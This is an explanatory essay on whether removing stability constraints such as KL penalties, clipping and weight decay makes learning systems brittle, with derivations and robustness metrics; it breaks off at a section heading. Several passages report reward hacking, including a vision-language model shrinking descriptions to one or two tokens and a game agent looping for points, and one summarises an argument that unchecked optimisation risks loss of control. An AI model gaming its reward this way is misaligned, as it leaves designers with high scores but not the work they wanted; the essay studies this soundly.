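# Does removing stability constraints make learning systems brittle? Short-term performance against long-term robustness

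## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A machine-learning system improves through many small changes to its internal settings, each meant to raise a numerical score. Engineers usually limit these changes. A stability constraint is any limit during training on how far, how fast or in what way a learning system may change, or on how sharply its output may react to its input. Loosening such a constraint often raises the score, but some researchers in control engineering, machine learning and AI safety suspect that it later makes the system brittle, so that a small or ordinary change in conditions causes a large loss of performance.

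*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) gives a small example of the choice involved. Wright and Suhr trained a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) to describe one object in a photograph so that a listener could pick it out. A second model stood in for the listener by predicting where a person would look after each word. The describing model earned a reward of 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) until the predicted gaze reached the object. Later tokens earned nothing, except for the one that marks the end of a description. Wright and Suhr subtracted a penalty from this reward, which grew as the model's word choices moved further from those of the model they started with.

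Then they repeated the training without the penalty. Late in the run, the unpenalised model earned the higher reward on images kept out of training. But its descriptions had shrunk to one or two tokens on average, against about five words for models trained with the penalty, and it did worse in the overall evaluation, which measures whether a listener finds the object and how many words it takes. The reward is easier to satisfy, because a description of one or two tokens can get full marks on every token if the simulated gaze lands in the right place.

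Wright and Suhr call the result reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task well. On that reading, the reward was a poor measure of good description, and the penalty had kept the model from exploiting the reward's flaws. But a model can also lose abilities that scores under training conditions don't measure, such as coping with unfamiliar pictures or listeners. Reward hacking calls for a better reward, but this loss of ability could persist even with a perfect one.

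Dropping the penalty does not always end this way. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that in runs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, training stayed stable without the penalty and the model did not move far from its starting point. The paper's explanation is that the reward was consistent enough to guide learning without the penalty.

### Scores and what they stand for

Most training methods amount to maximising a score or, with the sign reversed, minimising a loss. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) write this quantity as the sum of two parts. The first is feedback on performance, such as prediction error or reward. The second is a weight multiplied by a set of regularisation terms, which favour simpler or better-behaved solutions. In the gaze experiment, the first part is the listener's reward and the second includes the penalty, so loosening the constraint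 means lowering the weight.

Maier and colleagues add that regularisation is necessary only because data and computing power are limited, and that with unlimited amounts of both, the feedback alone would suffice. This is a reasonable argument for loosening constraints, since a team with more data may need less of a constraint that compensates for scarce data. But it assumes that the feedback measures the right thing.

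The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is what the designers wanted that score to stand for. The two often diverge. Maier and colleagues cite a well-known case in which an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners looped endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. Language models offer subtler examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes raters who prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. A scoring model fitted to their choices may reward length itself, and training against that score can then produce answers that are long and less useful.

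Such scores are used late in the training of a language model. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text across an enormous corpus. This gives it broad abilities, but predicting text is not the task its makers have in mind. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a narrower task. In the sequence Zhao describes, engineers first fine-tune the model on curated answers and then optimise it against people's comparisons between pairs of answers. During this last stage, training keeps the model close to a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before the stage began.

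The last stage commonly uses reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns from the consequences of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the standard loop. The agent receives a description of the current situation (the state) and selects an action, and the environment returns a number (the reward) and a new state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from states. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of later rewards, each multiplied by a factor gamma for every step of delay. With gamma at 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1.25, or 3.25. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Unlike supervised learning, which supplies the correct answer to each example, reinforcement learning supplies only a grade for what the agent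 did. The agent's actions also affect which states come next, so the training data change whenever the policy does, which can make training unstable.

In the hypothesis about stability constraints, short-term performance is what engineers measure during training or soon after it, and long-term robustness is how much of that performance remains when conditions change or training continues. This differs from short-sightedness within a task. Bista describes a drone that relays wireless signals and earns a high immediate reward by hovering over a crowd until its battery runs out. A policy that plans further ahead would send it to recharge, and a higher gamma can help to produce such a policy. But a policy can plan hundreds of steps ahead and still be optimal only for the reward and conditions of its training.

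### How far a model has moved

The penalty in the gaze experiment uses KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compute it, take each possible outcome, find the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × ln[new(y) / old(y)]

KL divergence is in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with a base-2 logarithm. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping them generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

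A KL penalty turns this measure into a price. Training then maximises

expected reward − beta × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where beta sets the price of each nat. Zhao proves that the best distribution has a simple form. Multiply the reference model's probability for each output by exp(reward / beta), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A coin is enough to show the effect. Let the reference be a fair coin, give heads a reward of 1 and tails 0, and set beta to 1. Heads then has weight 0.5 × e, about 1.36, and tails has 0.5, so the best coin lands heads 1.36 / 1.86 = 73.1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the fair coin is

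0.731 × ln(0.731 / 0.5) + 0.269 × ln(0.269 / 0.5) ≈ 0.11 nats

This coin earns 0.73 in expected reward and keeps 0.62 after the penalty. A coin that always lands heads earns 1 but lies 0.69 nats away and keeps only 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 of the fair coin left alone. Lowering beta changes the balance:

| Beta | Best probability of heads | KL divergence from the fair coin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
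| 10 | 52.5% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.69 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.69 |

The small difference between the two bottom rows can matter for a language model, because many outputs may share the top reward. If beta is even slightly above zero, the best distribution still divides its probability among those outputs in the reference model's proportions, so fluent sentences keep their advantage over odd ones. At exactly zero, this preference disappears. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point formally: the objective then depends only on expected reward, not on the starting model, which makes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities acquired earlier, possible.

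KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from a reference model, but not whether the move was good. A model that always gives one answer, to which the reference model assigned a one-in-a-million chance, has moved 13.8 nats whether the answer is brilliant or useless. A KL penalty can therefore hold back real improvement as well as reward hacking. KL divergence is still a convenient gauge of optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training has pushed a system towards a high score.

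### When conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it is used in. Zhao's examples include a medical model that moves from one hospital to another and a vision system that gets a new camera. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution. The expected error on the new distribution equals the expected error on the old one plus a term for the effect of the shift. Standard theory about learning from finite samples covers only the first of these.

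Shifts differ in what changes and what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not, as when a clinic begins to see older patients with the same diseases. Under label shift, the frequency of the answers changes, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Under concept shift, the rule connecting inputs to answers changes, so learning the old rule well doesn't guarantee success with the new one. The mixture of groups in the data can also change while the task stays the same.

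Zhao uses a toy model to show how a system can score well despite a hidden weakness. Each input has two features. The core feature determines the answer everywhere, while the shortcut feature agrees with the answer at a rate that varies from place to place. If that rate is 95% in the training data, a system that relies only on the shortcut is right 95% of the time there, but only 10% of the time in a place where the rate is 10%. If the rate is the same throughout the training data, nothing in the data shows that the shortcut is unstable.

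No system is robust to every shift, because a new environment could assign any answer to inputs the training data didn't cover. Anyone who claims robustness therefore has to say which shifts they mean. Some shifts come from training itself. People compare answers from one version of a model, engineers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and optimisation then moves the model towards answers unlike any that people compared. Zhao explains that the scores for these new answers are extrapolations. A KL penalty slows this drift, so it matters for robustness even before the outside world changes.

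### The hypothesis in four premises

Stated as an argument, the hypothesis has four premises:

1. Loosening a stability constraint raises measured performance in the short run.
2. Beyond some point the rise no longer reflects what the designers wanted.
3. At equal measured performance, the less constrained system loses more under distribution shift.
4. Those losses are abrupt and large, not gradual.

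The third premise compares systems "at equal measured performance" to avoid an unfair comparison. Suppose one system falls from 90% to 70% in new conditions and another falls from 80% to 65%. The first loses more points but still performs better. We can tell whether loosening the constraint made it more fragile than expected from its starting score only if we account for the difference in starting scores.

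Any of the premises can fail without the others. If the first is false for some constraint, removing it brings no gain, and engineers have little reason to try. If the second is false, the extra performance is real, though it may still vanish in new conditions. If the second holds but the third does not, the problem is the proxy reward, not brittleness, and a better reward would fix it without tightening training again. The fourth premise matters most to people monitoring a deployed system, because a sudden decline may not leave them time to notice and retrain, as a slow one would.

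The hypothesis also has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, unconstrained optimisation always ends in catastrophic failure, meaning performance below a floor fixed in advance, such as the level people would have reached without the system. Maier and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that some gap between the designers' intent and the trained system's behaviour is unavoidable, that strong optimisation can widen it until the two are opposed, and that nobody can tell beforehand at what point this will happen. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, set either by stopping early enough to leave a margin or by restricting what the model can represent. They expect continued optimisation without such a limit to lead towards irreversible loss of control.

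Even they call the harmful outcome plausible by default but not certain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), whose mathematics they build on, distinguish a weak and a strong form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal under the weak form and harmful under the strong form. Which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. Saying that the outcome is always harmful is a stronger claim still. The forum post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* calls an objective catastrophic relative to a chosen level only if the expected value to humans falls below that level and stays there as optimising power grows. This must hold for every starting point and every optimiser, so a single exception would refute the claim for that objective.

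The weak form of the claim is that some constraints, in some settings, make a system more robust but lower its score. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022) make a similar argument about the control of physical systems in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*. The same controller can be stable for some values of a system's physical parameters and unstable for others. A learning agent that ignores this boundary may assign high value to actions that cause instability in a few cases, provided they raise the expected return overall. The policy then performs well on average but is unsafe for particular machines, so Song and colleagues propose adding explicit stability constraints to training.

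Both forms could be false. The strong form is false if even one system keeps working under unlimited optimisation with no constraint. The weak form is false if constraints add no robustness, or if those that do add it don't lower the score, since there would then be no trade-off. Even if the weak form is true, an engineer still has to find out which constraint protects against which change, and how much performance to give up for it.

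## What counts as a stability constraint

Stability constraints differ in what they restrict. A penalty can keep a model's answers close to those of an earlier model, while a cap on the size of each update limits how fast the model changes but lets it end up almost anywhere. Common constraints fall into five kinds: closeness to a reference model, limits on step size, limits on how sharply outputs change with inputs, protection of earlier learning, and staying within the data already seen.

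### Closeness to a reference model

The usual tool here is the KL penalty. A short rearrangement shows why the best distribution under it is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward / beta) and rescaled. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − beta × Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)]

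Since r(y) equals beta × ln[exp(r(y)/beta)], the two sums combine into one:

−beta × Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/beta))]

The quantities p(y) exp(r(y)/beta) do not generally add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, q*. The objective then becomes

beta × ln Z − beta × KL(q ‖ q*)

Only the second term depends on q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is q = q*:

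q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, as in the earlier coin example, the formula gives odds of exp(1/beta) to 1 in favour of the better one. These odds correspond to the probabilities in that example, 73.1% at a beta of 1 and 99.995% at a beta of 0.1.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/beta) as the evidence. On this reading, how tightly a given beta constrains an answer depends on that answer's prior probability. If the better answer starts at one in a million instead of one in two, a beta of 0.1 raises it only to about 2%. The formula also depends on reward divided by beta, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. We can therefore tell little from beta about how tight the constraint is unless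 we also know the scale of the rewards.

Without the penalty, the model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward, as it did in the gaze experiment. Early stopping, which ends training while the score is still rising, is a cruder way to keep a model near its starting point. Without it, the model has more time to move away from that point.

### Limits on step size

In its basic form, training repeats one update: new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and the gradient shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. A low learning rate makes every step small. Gradient clipping limits the occasional huge gradient by shrinking any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c, without changing its direction.

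Clipping in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, works on probabilities instead. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability under the policy that produced the current batch of data. Let A be the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

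where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take ε = 0.2 and A = 1. Raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 raises the objective from 1 to 1.2, but raising it further to 1.5 adds nothing. As *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range.

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push an action's probability ratio past 1.2, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from going higher. Updates for other actions change the same weights and can carry the ratio past 1.2, and the clipped term does nothing to pull it back. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) concludes that PPO cannot enforce a strict bound, and that engineers can add a KL term to limit how far the policy moves. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the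 ratio for one sampled token is a noisy measure of how much the whole distribution has changed. The ratio also resets with each batch, so an action whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten batches ends up about 6.2 times as likely as it was at the start.

Training can fail when a limit on step size is removed, even briefly. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) raised the learning rate in a single spike while three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, were learning to control a simulated running robot. The three had performed comparably before the spike, but PPO collapsed and did not recover, while SAC and TD3 stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues did not alter the algorithms, so PPO's clipping evidently did not make up for the lost limit on the learning rate.

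### Limits on how sharply outputs react to inputs

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if, for any two inputs,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

With L = 5, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the smallest valid L is the length of the weight vector. In a deep network, the layers' factors multiply, so ten layers that can each stretch a difference by a factor of 2 can together stretch it by a factor of up to 1,024.

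Weight decay limits this sensitivity indirectly. It adds (alpha/2) × ‖w‖² to the loss, where w stands for the weights, so every update also pulls them towards zero. Without this term, a linear classifier that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights. This doesn't change its decisions, but it makes its scores increasingly sensitive to the input.

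Weight decay can also change what a network learns. Zhao discusses networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. They may memorise the training sums early and learn the general rule only much later. Stronger weight decay often shortens the delay, because it keeps changing the network after the training error is almost zero. If regularisation is weak, or training stops as soon as the network fits its data, the network may never learn the rule.

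A model's sensitivity to its inputs is different from its sensitivity to its weights. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalise the squared length of the gradient, which favours solutions whose reward changes little when the weights move slightly. This restricts the route training takes, but it does not guarantee that a slightly altered photograph will get the same label. Adversarial training addresses that problem more directly by training on deliberately altered inputs.

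### Protection of earlier learning

Replay counters catastrophic forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the effect in a simplified model that blends an old behaviour with a new one. If 10% of the examples in supervised training show the old behaviour, that behaviour has a 10% share at the optimum, and if none do, its share falls to zero.

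A second method, elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty

(strength/2) × Σ F_i × (w_i − w_i,old)²

where F_i estimates how much the model's outputs on the old task depend on weight i. Moving a weight with F = 100 costs a hundred times as much as moving one with F = 1 by the same amount. Without the penalty, new training can change an important weight as freely as an idle one.

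This looks like closeness to a reference model, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, note that elastic weight consolidation approximately minimises KL divergence. But the data used to measure the divergence matters. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a model's forgetting of an old task is bounded by how far it has moved on text from that task. A penalty computed on the current task prevents forgetting only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that the reference is usually the base model, so the KL penalty preserves only what that model could already do. It does not protect a skill learned halfway through training, whereas replay can include examples of that skill.

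### Staying within the data already seen

Some constraints rule out unfamiliar outputs altogether. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tests training methods on arithmetic puzzles, uses the tokens the reference model is likely to produce as a proxy for familiar outputs. At each step, the trained model can choose only from the reference model's top-p vocabulary, the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

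Suppose the reference model gives four tokens probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%, and p is 90%, so only the first two are allowed. The trained model may put all its probability on the second token, a move of 1.2 nats, without penalty, but it may never choose the third, however high the reward. With a KL penalty, the model would be penalized for that move to the second token, but it could also choose the third if it accepted a penalty. A KL penalty forbids a token only when the reference probability is exactly zero, since the penalty is then infinite. Zhao notes that language models rarely assign a token a probability of exactly zero, though whole sentences can be extremely unlikely.

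A stability constraint such as a KL penalty matters most when the reward comes from a model trained on limited data. In *(N,K)-Puzzle*, training against a learned reward model raised performance for the first 2,500 steps, but performance then fell below the baseline as the system began to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. When the reward was based on checking responses against the correct answer, performance kept improving and the KL penalty was unnecessary.

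### Algorithmic stability

"Stability" has a different meaning in learning theory, where an algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any test example by at most s. Taking an average is a simple case, since replacing one of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 changes their mean by at most 0.001. Bousquet and Elisseeff developed this idea in *Stability and Generalization* (2002) to bound the gap between training and test error.

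A model scores too well on its training data only if it has adapted to those particular examples. One can measure this by training once with an example and once with a substitute in its place, then comparing the two models' losses on the substitute. Zhao proves that the average difference equals the expected gap between test and training loss, so the expected gap can't exceed s.

Some stability constraints produce this property. Suppose that each example's loss changes by at most L per unit of movement in the weights, and that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least alpha in every direction. Choosing the weights with the lowest average loss on N examples then gives

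s ≤ 4L² / (alpha × N)

Weight decay can supply the curvature. With L = 1, alpha = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, s is at most 0.004. For stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one randomly chosen example at a time, a similar bound for smooth convex (bowl-shaped) losses is 2L²/N times the sum of the step sizes. Smaller steps and earlier stopping both lower this bound. These guarantees do not apply directly to deep networks, whose losses are not convex. A looser bound also does not prove that the actual gap is larger.

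Algorithmic stability also doesn't measure how a system performs when conditions change, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A classifier that relies on a shortcut feature can be very stable because thousands of training examples support the shortcut, so replacing one makes almost no difference. The classifier still fails wherever the shortcut stops working, and the brittleness hypothesis concerns this kind of failure.

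### Hard cases

Early stopping is a constraint even though it adds no penalty to the objective. Under plain gradient descent with gradients clipped to length c, the weights cannot move further than c times the sum of the learning rates. With c = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, 500 steps can move the weights at most 0.5. Doubling either the number of steps or the learning rate doubles this limit.

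Distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, though. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. KL divergence on the new task, calculated from the old model's probabilities, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%.

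Periodically replacing the reference model makes the constraint looser than its beta suggests. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) introduced such resets because the KL term can come to dominate a long run and stall learning. If every round of training reaches its own optimum, each multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/beta), so k rounds multiply them by exp(kr/beta). Ackermann and colleagues show that this gives the same optimum as a single round with beta/k. Ten rounds at a beta of 1 would thus raise the better of the two equally likely answers from 50% to 99.995%, just as one round at 0.1 would.

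The two procedures can produce different results even when they share an optimum. Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed reference at a beta of 0.06 with resets at a beta of 0.3, which have the same optimum after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the resets scored clearly higher on a separate "gold" model that stood in for the true reward. So the training path can matter as well as the nominal strength of the penalty.

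Learning only from a system's own samples can also act as a stability constraint. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two different right answers 30% and 10% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives 75% and 25%, a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the original distribution. Supervised training on examples that always show the rarer right answer would move the model 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that give only right answers, the one produced by discarding wrong answers is closest to the original in KL divergence. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also reaches the closest successful policy, even without a KL penalty.

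Researchers disagree about how much this constrains a real model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that samples from the initial model alone do not protect earlier abilities well enough, but that regenerating them during training can. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) trained small "student" models to match larger "teachers" on text written by either the student or the teacher. Which model wrote the text made little difference to forgetting, but the learning rate mattered much more. Average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at five times that rate.

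These results don't contradict the proof, because Piskorz and colleagues trained the model to match the teacher's probabilities regardless of who wrote the text, whereas a right-or-wrong reward lets the model settle on the nearest successful answer. The results do show that training a model on its own samples doesn't replace a low learning rate.

Normalisation layers are the hardest case to classify because they are part of the network itself. Such a layer typically subtracts the mean from the previous layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the previous layer's weights by 10 therefore leaves the normalised output unchanged, but it shrinks the gradient with respect to those weights to a tenth. Under plain gradient descent, each step then changes the weights by a hundredth as much relative to their size. The layer therefore automatically limits the relative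 step size as the weights grow. Applying weight decay to the previous layer keeps its weights small and these relative steps large, which is nearly the opposite of weight decay's usual role. Normalisation also does not reliably limit sensitivity to inputs, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences.

By these standards, no trained network is fully unconstrained, because every training run has a starting point, an architecture, a finite step size and an end. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), methods that drop all explicit regularisation still rely on clipping, selective sampling and normalisation to keep training stable. When Ackermann and colleagues trained chat models with "no regularisation", they still clipped gradients at 1.0, used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and stopped training early.

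The opposite mistake is to count a term as a constraint when it doesn't constrain the model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines a way of coding the KL penalty that averages ln[q(y)/p(y)] over the model's own samples and adds the result to the loss. The software treats the samples as fixed when it computes the gradient, so the average gradient is Σ q(y) × ∇ln q(y), which equals the gradient of Σ q(y). This is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. The penalty therefore adds noise but no average pull towards the reference model, whatever the value of beta. Including the same estimate in the reward instead gives the correct gradient.

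Systems are therefore constrained to different degrees, and a comparison between two of them means little unless it states which constraint the engineers loosened and by how much. For example, an experiment could test whether a model becomes more brittle when beta falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while the reward scale, learning rate, clipping threshold and number of steps stay the same.

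## What brittleness is and how it is measured

A measure of brittleness has to relate the size of a loss in performance to the size of the change in conditions that caused it. Most measures give the loss from one particular change. Others give the loss at several sizes of change, or the smallest change that would make performance unacceptable.

### What brittleness is not

A system can perform badly without being brittle. A classifier that labels 40% of scans correctly at one hospital and 39% at another is poor at both, but changing hospitals hardly affects it. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 60% is brittle, even though it is still more accurate than the first.

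Inconsistency between runs is a separate fault from brittleness because it appears while conditions stay the same. It matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US standards institute NIST, lists inconsistency and brittleness to rewording as different problems. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of attempts. One always fails the same 30% of tasks, so its users can give those tasks to people. The other has a 70% chance of success on every task, so nobody can predict which attempts will fail. Neither is brittle if its success rate stays at 70% when users reword their requests.

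Inconsistency is easy to mistake for brittleness, though. If the unpredictable agent attempts 100 tasks twice under identical conditions, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. A 6-point drop after the tasks are reworded may therefore be due to chance.

Vulnerability to deliberate attack differs from brittleness because an attacker searches for the most damaging change. In a linear model with d inputs, the worst change typically moves the output √d times as far as a random change of the same length. For an image with 10,000 pixel values, that makes the attack about 100 times as effective, so a classifier can fail under attack and still work on images from a new camera. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks and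 added noise, is at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

Training collapse is a sudden fall in performance during training. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a spike in the learning rate made PPO collapse even though the task had not changed. Engineers can see this in the training scores and return to an earlier version of the model. Brittleness doesn't show up in those scores, because it concerns conditions that training did not include.

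### Drops, ratios and worst groups

The simplest measures compare accuracy before and after a shift:

accuracy drop = in-distribution accuracy − out-of-distribution accuracy

accuracy ratio = out-of-distribution accuracy / in-distribution accuracy

In a hypothetical comparison, model A scores 80% in-distribution and 68% out-of-distribution, so its drop is 12 points and its ratio is 0.85. Model B scores 90% and 74%, so its drop is 16 points and its ratio is 0.82. A looks more robust on both measures, but B makes fewer errors out-of-distribution.

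Both measures favor models with low initial accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes scores 10% on every test set, so its drop is zero and its ratio is a perfect 1. Both measures also hide how much errors grow when accuracy starts high. A drop of 2 points triples the errors of a model that starts at 99% accuracy, but adds only 5% to the errors of one that starts at 60%.

An average can also conceal a failure that affects only some cases. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of several groups:

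worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g)

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time for one group of patients and 40% of the time for another, and the first group makes up 95% of a clinic's patients and the second 5%. Average accuracy is 95.1%, but worst-group accuracy is 40%. If the two groups become equally common, average accuracy falls to 69%. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, the average cannot fall below 40%, whatever the mix of patients.

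That guarantee covers only the groups that someone defined, and it fails if the cases within a group change. Small groups also make the measure noisy. With 20 patients in the weaker group, the standard error of accuracy on that group is about 11 percentage points.

### Effective and relative robustness

Whether a drop of 16 points is large depends on how much other models lose under the same shift. Taori and colleagues therefore took 78 classifiers that engineers had trained, without any special robustness method, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the shifted test sets usually rose predictably with accuracy on the ordinary one, so they fitted a line and used it as a baseline. Effective robustness is the distance above or below it:

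effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − baseline(in-distribution accuracy)

The line is straight when accuracies are plotted as logits. The logit of an accuracy p is ln[p / (1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds of being right. This scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where one percentage point changes the odds by the largest factor.

Suppose the baseline for models A and B is

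logit(out) = logit(in) − 0.8

Subtracting 0.8 from the logit multiplies the odds by exp(−0.8), or about 0.45. A's in-distribution odds of 4 to 1 become 1.8 to 1, which gives a predicted out-of-distribution accuracy of 64.3%. A scores 68%, so its effective robustness is about +4 points. B's odds of 9 to 1 become about 4 to 1, which gives a predicted accuracy of 80.2%. B scores 74%, so its effective robustness is about −6 points.

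The baseline also shows why raw drops are hard to compare. On it, a model that starts at 50% loses 19 points, one that starts at 90% loses 10, and one that starts at 99% loses about 1, even though all three have an effective robustness of zero.

A method can raise effective robustness simply by lowering in-distribution accuracy, since a lower starting score lowers the prediction. Taori and colleagues add a second measure to catch this:

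relative robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy with the method − out-of-distribution accuracy without it

Suppose model A is model B retrained with a KL penalty. The penalty raises effective robustness by about 10 points, but its relative robustness is 68 − 74 = −6 points.

| Measure | Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | Which model makes fewer errors in the new conditions? | 68% | 74% |
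| Accuracy drop | How many more errors per 100 cases will the change bring? | 12 | 16 |
| Accuracy ratio | What share of its accuracy does the model keep? | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Effective robustness | Does the model do better than its starting score predicts? | +4 points | −6 points |
| Relative robustness of the penalty | Does the penalty improve accuracy in the new conditions? | −6 points | (comparison model) |

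Taori and colleagues found something similar in real models when they scored classifiers on the worst frame in a short stretch of video, where neighbouring frames look almost identical to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another, so they were less brittle than their starting accuracy would predict. But for those built on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, which means adversarial training had made them less accurate on the worst frames.

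Testing the hypothesis's third premise requires measuring effective robustness, because the premise compares systems at equal measured performance. An engineer deciding whether to keep a constraint also needs to know relative robustness. Removing the constraint could make a model more brittle and still be the right decision, as long as conditions change no more than they did in the test.

Effective robustness depends on which models define the baseline, and the baseline can consist of more than one line. The ImageNet-A test set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network score close to chance on it, while accuracy rises steeply among better models, so Taori and colleagues had to fit a separate line to each group. A single line could have made ordinary models appear unusually robust or brittle.

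### Models with different training data

Measuring effective robustness also requires an in-distribution test set, which is hard to choose when the models were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images. The out-of-distribution test was ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when the in-distribution test used ImageNet, but the result reversed when it used YFCC images.

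The invented baseline shows how such a contradiction can arise. Suppose a model scores 80% on data like its own training data, 70% on data like another model's training data, and 64% out-of-distribution. With 80% as the starting score, the baseline predicts almost exactly 64%, so the model has almost no effective robustness. With 70% as the starting score, the baseline predicts only 51%, so the same model appears to have an effective robustness of +13 points, because the unfamiliar test set lowered its starting score and made the later fall look small.

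Shi and colleagues correct for this by using one test set for each training source and fitting a plane instead of a line:

logit(out) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test 2) + b

The evaluation covered 148 models trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes) or mixtures of the two. When CIFAR-10 was the only in-distribution test, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, a related test set with a natural shift. Adding ImageNet as a second in-distribution test reduced this to 0.6 points and lowered the average error of the baseline's predictions from 2.2 points to just under 1.

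The correction requires a test set that matches each source of training data, and enough models to fit the plane. It also assumes that the training sources resemble each other more than they resemble the out-of-distribution data. It isn't needed when comparing two models trained on the same data with different values of beta, but it matters when comparing a fine-tuned model with its pretrained original, because fine-tuning adds a new kind of data.

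### More than one level of shift

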